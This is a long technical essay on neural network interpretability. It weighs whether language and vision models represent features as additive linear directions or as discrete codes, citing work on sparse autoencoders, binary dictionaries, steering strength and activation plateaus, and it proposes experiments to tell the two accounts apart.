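| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Addition clearly works far better than chance here, but it is less clear that the models learned it. The same researchers applied the test to a BERT model at several stages of training. The prediction had the true average among its five nearest neighbors 44% of the time, both before any training and after a million training steps. Requests about the same concepts tend to share words, so even an untrained network may give them similar vectors. Cosine similarity, however, improved on the shuffled baseline only after training began, and that advantage shrank from 14% after 20,000 steps to 5% after two million.

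Addition worked less well for building words from their parts. Guo and colleagues predicted word2vec vectors for words such as "weightily" by adding vectors for a root and its suffixes. The predictions were better than shuffled ones, but their average cosine similarity with the true vectors was only 0.44. Addition should fail altogether for some phrases, such as "hot dog", whose meaning is not "hot" plus "dog". Either account can handle these phrases by giving each its own entry.

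Every concept in this test was either present or absent, so the fitted vectors could be discrete codes as easily as directions. The results are evidence only against the hypothesis that each combination of concepts has its own code.

### A proof that generalization requires addition

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what a representation must look like if linear probes trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. In their setting, every input has a value for each of $k$ properties. They require the probes to classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted subset, and to give the same probabilities whichever subset it was. For properties with two values each, they prove that the activation vector for a combination $c$ must be

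$$z_c = u_{1,c_1} + u_{2,c_2} + \dots + u_{k,c_k},$$

where $u_{i,c_i}$ is a fixed vector for the value of property $i$. Changes in different properties must also be perpendicular.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on a standard classification loss tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. If this boundary has to stay the same for every permitted training set, all the training points must be equally close to it. Changing an object's shape then cannot move its representation towards or away from the boundary between red and blue, so the shift caused by shape is perpendicular to the shift caused by color.

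The formula describes a set of $k$ codebooks with one active code in each just as well as it describes a set of directions. For 10 properties with 10 values each, it uses the same 100 vectors as before. The two readings differ in how many dimensions they need. Uselis and colleagues show that linear probes with graded outputs can distinguish all 10<sup>10</sup> combinations only if the layer has at least 10 dimensions, and this minimum stays the same however many values each property has. If each probe may give only two outputs, one for a match and one for anything else, the minimum rises to 91.

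Real networks meet the condition only in part. Uselis and colleagues found that a sum of this kind could explain 40–60% of the variation in the activations of three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Probes trained on a tenth of all combinations also classified unseen combinations more accurately in models where the sum explained more of the variation. This correlation does not show that addition causes the generalization, because better models might score higher on both measures. About half of the variation also remains unexplained, and some of it could come from vectors for particular combinations.

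The theorem also requires identical probabilities, which is stricter than anything a working model needs. Because every input in the theorem has a value for every property, the layer needs at least as many dimensions as properties. Superposition avoids this limit because most features are absent from any given input, a case the theorem does not cover.

Another way to test addition would be to add several steering vectors at once. Suppose a fire direction and a music direction each change a model's output as expected. If the linear account is right, adding both should have the same effect as a text about fire and music. Researchers would have to check whether later layers respond as they do to such a text, since the vectors themselves add by construction. The steering experiments described so far don't test this, because Braun steered one behavior at a time and Tamkin and colleagues one topic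 at a time.

### Order and binding

A plain sum loses order as well as the pairing of colors with shapes. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a duck perched on a capybara has the same sum as a capybara perched on a duck. The theorem about unseen combinations does not address this loss, since it requires probes only to recognize which things are present. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out how attributes attach to objects and how objects relate in space.

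One solution is to transform each vector according to its role before adding:

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $x$ is the animal on top, $y$ is the animal underneath, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. Let the duck be (1, 0) and the capybara (0, 1). If $A$ copies a vector into the first two of four coordinates and $B$ copies it into the last two, a duck on a capybara becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and a capybara on a duck becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). The matrices need not use separate coordinates. Two random rotations of the same space usually keep the roles distinguishable, with more interference because there are now twice as many vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that attention does something similar, since each head applies its own matrix to the states it copies from other positions.

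This preserves addition by changing what counts as a feature. The layer now adds "duck on top" and "capybara underneath" instead of "duck" and "capybara". A sparse autoencoder would probably find two entries for each animal, which Wattenberg and Viégas call *echo features*. These can complicate steering. If a model stores the toxicity of the current word along one vector and that of the previous word along another, the best vector for detecting toxicity may be the wrong one for removing it. Codebooks would have the same duplication, with a code for each animal in each role.

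Other ways of binding are harder for both accounts to describe. In an *outer product*, the layer multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, so each ordered pair of features gets its own vector. For 1,000 features, role matrices need 2,000 vectors and outer products need a million. Most of these pairs would be too rare for any fitting method to find. Wattenberg and Viégas note that an early sparse autoencoder found no general feature for English prepositions but did find separate ones for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry. Outer products would produce this pattern, but feature splitting could also explain it.

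Language models may also link two tokens by giving them similar labels in a particular subspace. Feng and Steinhardt found evidence for this in 2023. The labels could differ arbitrarily from one text to the next, as long as labels for separate things are far apart. Neither a direction nor a code would then have a stable meaning in that subspace. Transformers also have less need to bind everything within one vector, because the duck and the capybara have their own positions in the text.

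Wattenberg and Viégas describe their arguments as conjectural, and the evidence they cite is mixed. One study of whether CLIP uses outer products or related schemes was largely negative. More telling is their report that language models seem to represent the "exclusive or" of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. If fire and music simply added, the activation vectors would satisfy

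$$h(\text{both}) + h(\text{neither}) = h(\text{fire}) + h(\text{music}).$$

If the vectors for fire and music just add, a linear probe's scores for fire alone and music alone must have the same sum as its scores for both and neither. No linear probe could then give high scores to the first two cases and low scores to the other two. If a linear probe does this, the vectors do not just add.

In the linear account, "exactly one of fire and music" can be a further feature with its own direction. This is reasonable for a few pairs. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. If a network had a separate direction for most of them, its representation would still be linear, but it would lose most of the compactness that made addition attractive.

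### Holding out chosen pairs

The most direct test would fit both descriptions to the same network while withholding chosen pairs of features. A researcher could collect activation vectors for texts about each of the 100 combinations of ten topics and ten settings, then withhold 20 combinations, making sure that every topic and setting still appears in the rest. The researcher would then fit a codebook with one active code, a set of codebooks that add their codes, and a sparse autoencoder to the remaining vectors, giving each about the same capacity in bits.

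If features add, single codes should fail badly on the withheld pairs. Suppose each state is the sum of a topic vector and a setting vector, where all the topic and setting vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and the codebook has one code for each pair it has seen. The closest code to a withheld pair has the right topic and the wrong setting, or the reverse. Its squared distance from the true state is 2, which is also the squared length of the state itself, so the code reconstructs the state no better than a vector of zeros would. The sum of the matching topic code and setting code reconstructs the state perfectly.

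In the second half of the test, researchers would intervene on the model's vector for a text about fire in a submarine, replacing the fire component with the music component. They would then compare the model's predictions with those for real texts about music in a submarine, which is a withheld pair. This step is needed because later layers might depend on a small part of the vector that even a good reconstruction misses.

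| Result on withheld pairs | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Single codes fail; sums of codes and the autoencoder both succeed | Features add, but the test does not show whether their strengths matter |
| Only the autoencoder succeeds | Strengths probably matter when features combine, unless the codebooks were badly fitted |
| Reconstruction succeeds but intervention fails | The vectors mostly add, but later layers use something specific to the combination |
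| Every method fails, though each works on artificial data with the same pairs withheld | The network probably has separate vectors for combinations |

The artificial data in the last row are needed because a fitting method can fail even when addition holds exactly. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) generated vectors as sums of known directions, with more features than dimensions. In their simplest case, the training data paired feature 1 with feature 2 and feature 2 with feature 3, and the test data paired feature 1 with feature 3. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both failed on the new pair. A linear probe can learn to detect feature 1 partly through feature 2 if the two always appear together.

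To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination for each input. With the true directions, this procedure was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations at predicting a label that depended on one feature, even with 10,000 features. With the autoencoder's learned directions, it did hardly better than the autoencoder, so the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions. An older method of learning directions reached 92% with up to 500 features, against 83% for linear probes, but it also failed with thousands of features.

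Supplying the concepts in advance may avoid this problem. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) describes a method that does this and trains only the decoder. The paper reports that the method handles new combinations of concepts in the prompt embeddings of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. But a method that starts from a list of concepts assumes part of what is being tested.

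Existing studies cover parts of the full test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld pairs, but that experiment used artificial data and no codebooks. They also applied their methods to activations from two language models, but could not test new combinations there because they knew of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Guo and colleagues withheld combinations in real text, and Uselis and colleagues did so in images, but neither group compared codebooks with autoencoders or changed a network's activations to test the result. The 90 sets of concepts in Guo and colleagues' requests would be an easy place to start, since they are already labeled and researchers can change Llama 2's activations.

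## Whether the strength of a feature carries information

Features may combine by addition and still be either on or off. The codebook and linear accounts differ on this point only if later layers use the size of a feature's coefficient, not just whether it is above zero.

### Three arguments against graded directions

Tamkin and colleagues object that one direction can hold several features. In the simplest case, a positive coefficient stands for one feature and a negative coefficient for another, and the two features never occur together. Weights of 1 and −1, each followed by a ReLU, separate them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, found an example in a small transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights held at zero. One channel was positive on an opening double quote and negative on an opening single quote.

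A single direction can also hold different features at different distances along it, as in the earlier example of a softmax applied to $(x,\ 2x-1,\ 5x-7)$. The first output is largest when $x < 1$, the second when $1 < x < 2$, and the third when $x > 2$. A network could therefore store smoke at 0.5, flames at 1.5 and an explosion at 2.5, and a researcher who labeled the whole direction "fire" would miss the distinction.

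This is a good reason to distrust the label, but it depends on the assumption that strength carries information. If the value of $x$ distinguishes smoke from an explosion, replacing it with "on" would lose that distinction.

The next argument is that a feature's strength could indicate either confidence or degree, as with the reading of 0.52 for fire. Comparing the strengths of two features also requires knowing how the later weights process each one. *DECODE* (2026), which studies errors in the automatic labeling of features, follows the usual practice of treating strength as a measure of how strongly the input expresses a concept. Researchers could check whether this holds for fire by using texts that vary confidence and degree separately, such as one about a match that is certainly lit and one about a house that may be burning.

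Codes don't remove the ambiguity. If the fire code stays off for the doubtful house fire, a researcher still has to find out whether the fire was too small or too uncertain to reach the code's threshold.

The remaining argument is that a network could "smuggle" important information through activations so weak that researchers ignore them. Tamkin and colleagues made this argument against the sparse autoencoders of 2023, which were trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature strengths (an L1 penalty). This penalty pushes strengths towards zero but does not force them to reach it. If a thousand features have roughly perpendicular directions of length 1 and a strength of only 0.02 each, their sum has a length of about 0.63, the same as one fairly strong feature.

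A TopK autoencoder prevents this, but it can still store information in weak entries that make the top $k$ and in the exact strengths of all $k$ entries. If 32 of 10,000 entries are active, the choice of entries can carry about 307 bits, and their strengths, at 8 bits each, can carry another 256.

Quirke and colleagues describe an entry in a TopK dictionary that fired inside Python docstrings in the top seven tenths of its range, but in all sorts of text in the lowest tenths. This pattern seems to be common, since *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early studies found dictionary entries easiest to interpret at their highest strengths. The smuggling argument therefore also applies to TopK autoencoders, in a narrower form.

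An autoencoder fitted to a trained network cannot change the activations that the network passes to later layers. The autoencoder's weak feature activations may represent information that later layers use, or they may be small corrections for a feature missing from the dictionary. Only an intervention can distinguish these cases.

### Degrees as separate codes

The obvious objection to codes is that a code is either active or not, while many properties come in degrees. For example, a review can call a film watchable, good or superb. Tamkin and colleagues suggest using a separate code for each degree, or several codes at the same or neighboring positions. They also reply that their codebook models predict text well despite the restriction.

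Both schemes are possible, but they use up capacity. With a separate code for each of five degrees, 1,000 graded features would need 5,000 codes, half of a typical codebook. If each degree instead adds one more code, representing a superb film takes up five of the eight places in an attention head's codebook. The codes for different degrees must also point in different directions, because the layer selects codes by angle.

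Good predictions are weak evidence that the networks use their codes to represent a feature's strength. The 24-layer model with eight codes per attention head had a clearly higher loss than the original, and its MLP blocks could still pass on strength as a continuous value. A better test would be to give such a model reviews ranging from one star to five and see whether its codes change in a consistent order.

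### Dictionaries restricted to zero and one

Quirke and colleagues measured what a dictionary gains and loses when its strengths can only be 0 or 1. They worked with two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, and mainly used *skip-transcoders* in place of autoencoders. A transcoder has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input. The "skip" is an extra linear path from input to output, so the binary version computes

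$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{Binarise}\big[\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big] + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ is continuous, so it can carry graded information that bypasses the binary entries. The results therefore probably understate how much is lost by using on–off entries alone.

Most training runs used 10 billion tokens. On the smaller model, Quirke and colleagues trained dictionaries with $k$ from 16 to 128, usually three times each from different random starts. On the larger model, they used $k = 32$ and a single run. The binary dictionaries explained less of the variation in the activations than the continuous ones did, and their reconstructions raised the language model's next-token loss more when put back into it. Some of this gap may come from the difficulty of training, because rounding to 0 or 1 blocks the gradient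 and training has to use a smooth substitute. With Adam, the standard optimizer, nearly all the entries in the binary autoencoders stopped being used, so the researchers had to switch optimizers.

The readability test covered 100 entries from each of four layers. Llama 3.1, a language model, wrote an explanation of each entry from examples, then used the explanation to predict where the entry would fire. In the *detection* task, it judged whether the entry fired anywhere in a passage, and in the *fuzzing* task, whether the entry fired on a highlighted token. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

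On the smaller model, the binary transcoders matched or beat the continuous ones in fuzzing at every layer and every $k$. When the researchers weighted each entry by how often it fired, the binary transcoders often did worse, and they concluded that the continuous ones were slightly ahead overall. But the weighting did not reverse the result on the larger model:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Continuous |
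|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This was only one run, and oddly, the continuous detection score is 0.670 both with and without weighting. Still, the larger model's results do not support the conclusion that binary entries lose their advantage with frequency weighting.

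The weighted scores fell because some binary entries fired very often. In layer 9 of the smaller model, the most frequent one fired on over half of all tokens and had no recognizable theme, while no continuous entry fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suggest that these entries had taken on information that would otherwise go into weak activations. They suspect, but say they cannot prove, that any such description must mix some unrelated meanings.

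A less drastic explanation is that dictionaries that cannot record strengths may favor frequent entries because they can carry more information. An entry that fires on one token in a thousand can carry about 0.011 bits per token, while one that fires on half of them can carry a full bit. Suppose that a layer contains a quantity that varies on every token, and the dictionary marks whether it is above or below its median. That entry fires half the time, and its examples look random because the tokens just above the median hardly differ from those just below. The quantity could still have a clear meaning that is visible only across its full range. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that entries that fire on more than 10% of tokens in continuous autoencoders are not merely training errors. We should not assume that frequent entries in binary autoencoders are errors either.

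Removing entries from the model showed that unreadable entries matter too. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary entries of layer 9 by fuzzing score into groups with about the same total number of firings, then set each group to zero. Nearly all the groups had about the same effect on the loss, and only two very readable groups had a larger one.

A binary entry can also have an unclear boundary. One entry with perfect scores fired on "search", "looking" and "quest", but did not fire on some other uses of the same words. The scores did not reflect this because they were based on comparing passages where the entry fired with random passages, few of which mention searching.

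The researchers also tested the dictionaries with *sparse probing*, which trains a classifier to detect a concept from only a few entries. They report that the binary versions did worse before finetuning and better after it. (Finetuning here means further training of the dictionary so that the language model's predictions stay close to the originals.) Their own table shows something else. These are the scores, with standard errors over three runs:

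| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Binary, one entry per group | Continuous, finetuned | Binary, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 ± 1.7 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 69.5 ± 1.0 | 69.1 ± 2.1 | 64.0 ± 0.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 ± 0.4 | 66.9 ± 3.5 | 67.6 ± 0.2 | 60.4 ± 0.7 | 67.8 ± 1.5 |
| 18 | 64.7 ± 2.1 | 68.2 ± 1.0 | 68.7 ± 1.2 | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 0.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 ± 0.6 | 76.4 ± 0.8 | 76.8 ± 0.2 | 74.5 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.4 |

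The binary version did worse than the version with strengths at layer 0 and better at the other three layers, both before and after finetuning. Each of its leads before finetuning is smaller than two standard errors, so the results are best read as showing no clear harm from removing the strengths. This is not very surprising, because a classifier that only has to decide whether a concept is present needs strengths less than a network that has to predict the next word.

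Quirke and colleagues do not recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes and propose mixing binary and continuous entries. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the value of recording a feature's strength. Each dictionary learned its own entries, so the binary and continuous versions also differ in which features they contain.

### Weak activations and rounded strengths

Deleting weak activations can show whether they matter. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B by deleting dictionary entries that respond to one particular token, such as "et". As a control, it deleted other entries that were equally strong at the same positions. Deleting the single-token entries lowered the relevant token's score more than the controls did, even in the weakest quarter of activations. On a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and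 1 means a perfectly consistent one, the effect size was 0.27–0.43 in that quarter and 0.69–0.83 in the strongest.

So weak activations are not all noise. But the effect size measures how reliably an entry mattered more than its controls, not how much damage its removal did. The quarters also appear to contain different entries, so the result does not show that an entry's effect doubles when its activation doubles.

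Another approach is to keep the activations but round them. *SPARLING* (2023) describes small networks, trained on tasks other than language, with a very sparse middle layer. Rounding the nonzero activations to 16 levels lowered accuracy by only about 0.1%, and it did less harm in the sparser networks. If language models behave the same way, a few bits might be enough to record each feature's strength, which would put features somewhere between discrete codes and continuous directions. The 8-bit rounding by Ayonrinde and colleagues cannot test this, because 256 levels are nearly continuous.

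Researchers who use on–off features sometimes still want a measure of strength. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an on–off autoencoder whose labeling procedure requires identifying the strongest entries. The method therefore estimates each entry's strength from whether it is on and how often it usually fires. This can rank the entries within one text, but if the same fire entry is on for a birthday candle and a burning house, it gets the same estimated strength in both cases.

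### Steering in graded doses

Steering provides a more direct test of whether a model responds to degree, because researchers can add the same vector at several strengths and measure the effect of each. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyzed this in a simplified model and then tested eleven real ones. They add $\alpha v$ to the activation vector, where $v$ is the average activation for texts with a concept minus the average for texts without it. In the simplified model, the probability of the next token $z$ becomes

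$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}},$$

where $M(z)$ says how much more likely the token is, on a logarithmic scale, after texts with the concept than after texts without it.

The steering term in the exponent is proportional to $\alpha$, but the probabilities are not. Suppose a model's next word will be either one about fire or one about something else. The log-odds of the fire word start at −4, and each unit of strength adds 2. Its probability is then 2% without steering, 12% at a strength of 1, 50% at 2, 88% at 3 and 98% at 4. These probabilities form an S-shaped curve even though nothing inside the model has switched, so such a curve is no evidence for codes.

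A single token's probability can also rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. The logarithm of $p_\alpha(z)$ changes at a rate equal to $M(z)$ minus the average of $M$ over the model's current predictions. Stronger steering raises this average, and a token starts to lose probability once the average exceeds its own $M(z)$. With enough steering, nearly all the probability is on the tokens with the highest $M$.

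Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested steering towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and mathematics. For each strength, they generated 32 continuations of 12 prompts and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The proportion of continuations containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. Where it did not, the model had often begun to favor punctuation. At strengths near zero, the damage to general prediction grew with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadrupled the damage. At very large strengths the damage leveled off, because normalization leaves only the direction of the steering vector and the output no longer depends on the prompt.

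Effects can thus be proportional to strength only over a limited range, which differs between models and tasks. According to *FineSteer* (2026), the benefit for a Llama 3 model grew steadily as the strength rose from 1.5 to 4. For a Qwen 2.5 model, it was close to zero at 1.5, fairly stable from 2 to 3, and dropped sharply above 3. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports a more abrupt change in which tool a model chose to call. In eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters, the switch came at an estimated strength of 0.50–0.61, and accuracy did not decline at the higher strengths tested. But the score counts only the model's top choice, so even a smooth shift in preference would produce a jump.

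Side effects can grow along with the intended effect. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) found that plain steering towards a chosen value raised unrelated values in roughly the same proportion as the chosen one. Steering barely affects many concepts at any strength. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) classed only 5 of 23 groups of concepts as steerable in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, and 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion.

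Averages can also hide the shape of individual responses. If the response to each prompt switches abruptly, but at a different strength, the average over many prompts rises smoothly. Braun suggests that inputs may differ widely in the strength they need, and cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which a sizable share of inputs moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Researchers should therefore plot the response to each prompt separately, using log-odds instead of probabilities.

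Even if later layers respond in exact proportion to the strength a researcher imposes, the network might not use the differences in strength that arise without intervention. The imposed strength may also be far outside the normal range.

### A count stored as a strength

One circuit in the Python model of Gao and colleagues clearly uses the strength of a feature. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An early attention head detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and writes the average to a single channel, whose magnitude represents the depth of nesting. A later head compares this magnitude with a threshold, and the result determines whether the model writes one bracket or two.

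If the model works this way, it should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket. In a 10-token list, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2. In a 40-token nested list, two brackets give an average of only 0.05, less than for the short flat list. The full model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and its errors followed the channel's magnitude. Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed in the same way, which suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to networks with few weights.

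Gao and colleagues also came closest to testing whether whole circuits need strengths. They designed 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, and cut the network down to the smallest circuit that performed each one. They then forced every node in the circuit (a neuron or a single channel) to take one of two values, $\ell$ or $r$:

$$\psi(x) = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } x < (\ell + r)/2, \\ r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

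To give the circuit a fair chance, they chose starting values for each node that did the least harm and introduced the step gradually.

Many circuits still worked when their nodes were reduced to two values, although the results were very noisy. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights tended to tolerate this better. So did models of the same size with more nonzero weights, even though their circuits were larger and less interpretable. Some nodes could not be reduced to two values. The nesting channel needed three, for positions outside a list, in a flat list, and in a nested list. The values of certain attention channels grew steadily through the text so that the model would attend more to recent tokens.

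This is good evidence that both kinds of feature can exist in one network. It probably overstates how many are on–off, because every task has a yes-or-no answer and each circuit contains only what its task requires. A node that supplies one bit for choosing a closing quote may supply more information to the rest of the model.

### Keeping the features and shuffling their strengths

To isolate the value of strengths, an experiment has to leave the network and the set of active features unchanged. Let $S$ be the set of dictionary entries active at a token, with strengths $z_i$ and directions $a_i$. A researcher would replace the activation vector $x$ with

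$$\tilde x = x + \sum_{i \in S} (\tilde z_i - z_i)\,a_i$$

and run the rest of the model. The new strength $\tilde z_i$ can be the entry's average when active, or its strength in another text, chosen at random from those in which it is active. The second version shuffles the strengths across inputs. Adding the change to $x$, instead of using the autoencoder's reconstruction, keeps the autoencoder's own errors out of the result.

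Shuffling distorts the entries' contributions more than averaging does. If the directions have length 1, replacing an entry's strength with its average changes its contribution by a mean squared distance equal to the variance of the strength, and shuffling changes it by twice as much. For a fire entry whose strength is 0.2 in half of its texts and 0.9 in the other half, the mean squared distance is 0.12 with averaging and 0.25 with shuffling.

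The damage would need a scale. One option is

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where $L$ is the next-token loss and "removed" means that all the active entries are set to zero. If $R$ is close to 0, the strengths matter little once the model has the right features. If it is close to 1, the wrong strengths are about as harmful as having no features at all. Rounding the strengths to 2, 4 or 16 levels in the same setup would show how many levels the model needs.

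$R$ could also be high because shuffling produces vectors that don't normally occur in the model. It would help to run one control that restores $\tilde x$ to the length of $x$, and another that moves $x$ by the same distance in a random direction. If the random move does as much damage, the loss of information about strength doesn't explain the high $R$.

No published study appears to have run this test on a sparse autoencoder for an ordinary language model. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes the reverse test, which keeps the strengths but assigns them to the wrong entries. This greatly worsened the reconstruction for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B. The result confirms that the choice of features matters, which both accounts predict.

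Researchers could first test the method on the circuits that Gao and colleagues found. Shuffling the quote channel's values among texts that all open with a double quote should leave the closing quote unchanged. Shuffling the nesting channel's values among lists of different depths should make the model close them with the wrong number of brackets.

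## Whether networks respond in steps or smoothly

The shuffling test needs a dictionary of features, so its result would depend on the quality of the autoencoder. Researchers can look for discreteness without a dictionary by interpolating between the states for two texts, from $h_A$ at $t = 0$ to $h_B$ at $t = 1$, and measuring the output along the way. If $g$ is the rest of the network, the relative distance

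$$D(t) = \frac{\|g(h_t) - g(h_A)\|}{\|g(h_B) - g(h_A)\|}$$

then runs from 0 to 1. If $g$ is purely linear, $D(t) = t$, which is a straight line. A strict codebook with one active code gives a single jump from 0 to 1.

No transformer is purely linear, so some curvature in the response is not evidence for codes. Normalization alone produces a little. Suppose $h_A$ and $h_B$ are equally long and at right angles, and a layer rescales every $h_t$ to the same length. The relative distance between the rescaled vectors is then 0.08 instead of 0.1 at $t = 0.1$, and the steepest slope is about 1.3 instead of 1. A response would have to be much steeper than this to be evidence for codes.

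### Interpolation between prompts

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, took GPT-2 small's activation vector for a real text at an early layer and rotated it in random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. They called this region of little change around a real activation vector an *activation plateau*. When they started from an artificial vector drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

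Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test across models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, using five models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair of prompts, they replaced the last token's residual stream after the first layer with 50 evenly spaced mixtures of the two prompts' states, and compared the results after the last layer.

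One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The model's top predictions were "quiet" and "a", respectively. In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for this pair was flat at both ends, with a sharp jump between them. For two prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues concluded that dissimilar prompts lie in different *stable regions*, within which the output hardly changes, and that similar prompts share a region.

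The conclusion about similar prompts is less secure. Because $D$ divides by the total change, a straight line could mean either a small, steady change within one region or a large, steady change in a part of the space that has no regions. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for similar prompts. If so, larger models have finer regions and would take more codes to describe.

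The main experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. The median curve was steeper in larger models of both families. It was nearly straight in models with random weights and grew steeper during training, so networks learn the steps. The steepening stopped earlier in the OLMo model with 1 billion parameters than in the one with 7 billion. The steepening could mean that the boundaries became sharper or that more pairs fell into different regions. Two-dimensional slices through the activation space of the larger OLMo model suggest that both happened. A smooth gradient turned into patches with increasingly sharp edges, and some patches seemed to split.

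Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. When they interpolated after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped near the middle.

### How the steps build up

That difference between layers is part of a pattern that Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) reported in *Activation plateaus*. They varied both the layer where they interpolated and the layer where they measured the effect in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper as the number of layers between those two increased. Early and late layers both sharpened the boundary, but early layers sharpened it more.

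To find the cause, they froze parts of the network at their average output over the whole path. Freezing the attention blocks had little effect, while freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. Attention was therefore not the main cause in this model, although it could in principle produce plateaus because its softmax pushes weights towards 0 or 1. Normalization was not necessary for the plateaus, since a version of GPT-2 Large that other researchers had fine-tuned to work without it gave almost the same curves.

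Layers can together produce a sharp step even if each layer's effect is gradual. Suppose each layer moves a state at position $t$ on the path to $3t^2 - 2t^3$, which pulls it gently towards the nearer end. A state 30% of the way along moves to 22% after one layer, 12% after two, 4% after three and 0.5% after four. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and about 58 after ten.

Later layers of GPT-2 Large continue to sharpen the step, which counts against a strict codebook at any one layer. If the next block responded only to the state's code, the step should be complete after that block. The network as a whole may still sort early states into a limited number of outcomes, but it does so over many layers, and a state partway through the network still carries some information about where on the path it started.

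### Noise suppression as a rival explanation

Plateaus can occur without codes, because later layers can respond to a direction through a threshold or a steep curve, as in the softmax and steering examples above. Janiak and colleagues measured the state before the model's final softmax, so that softmax cannot explain the plateaus they found, but the many thresholds in the MLP blocks might.

The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect these thresholds. Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, as in the pentagon, and the errors would grow from layer to layer if nothing removed them. A network that computes with such features should therefore suppress small, unwanted activations. Heimersheim and Mendel estimated that about 100 of perhaps 20,000 features are active in a real state. A random disturbance spreads thinly over thousands of features, so the activation of each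 one stays below its threshold.

This explains the small effect of random disturbances better than it explains the flat stretches between two prompts. The simplest noise filter subtracts 0.3 from each feature's strength and sets negative results to zero. A stray 0.1 becomes 0, while strengths of 0.5 and 0.9 become 0.2 and 0.6, so the filter removes noise but preserves differences in strength. On a path from a text with fire at 1 to one with music at 1, fire has fallen to 0.9 at $t = 0.1$, and its filtered value has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6. The relative distance after filtering is 0.10 at $t = 0.1$, 0.30 at $t = 0.3$ and 0.54 at $t = 0.5$, so it rises almost linearly.

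A plateau at the start of the path also requires later layers to respond very little when a feature that is present becomes moderately weaker. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that their explanation covers only the features that a disturbance turns on, not the slight weakening of those already active. The prompt experiments are therefore better evidence for on–off features than the random disturbances. They are not conclusive, because a response that levels off at high strengths would also give a plateau at both ends, even if later layers still responded differently to weak and moderate strengths.

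Noise suppression and a discrete code can both explain the same response. If a feature can only be 0 or 1, a layer that corrects 0.1 to 0 and 0.9 to 1 removes noise and quantizes at the same time. The two explanations compete only if features vary in degree and the correction preserves those differences.

It is also possible that a half-and-half mixture of two states, in the middle of the path, does not match any text, and that the network responds by moving it towards states that do occur. Heimersheim and Mendel concede that their plateaus might only show that "GPT2 is weird if you go off distribution".

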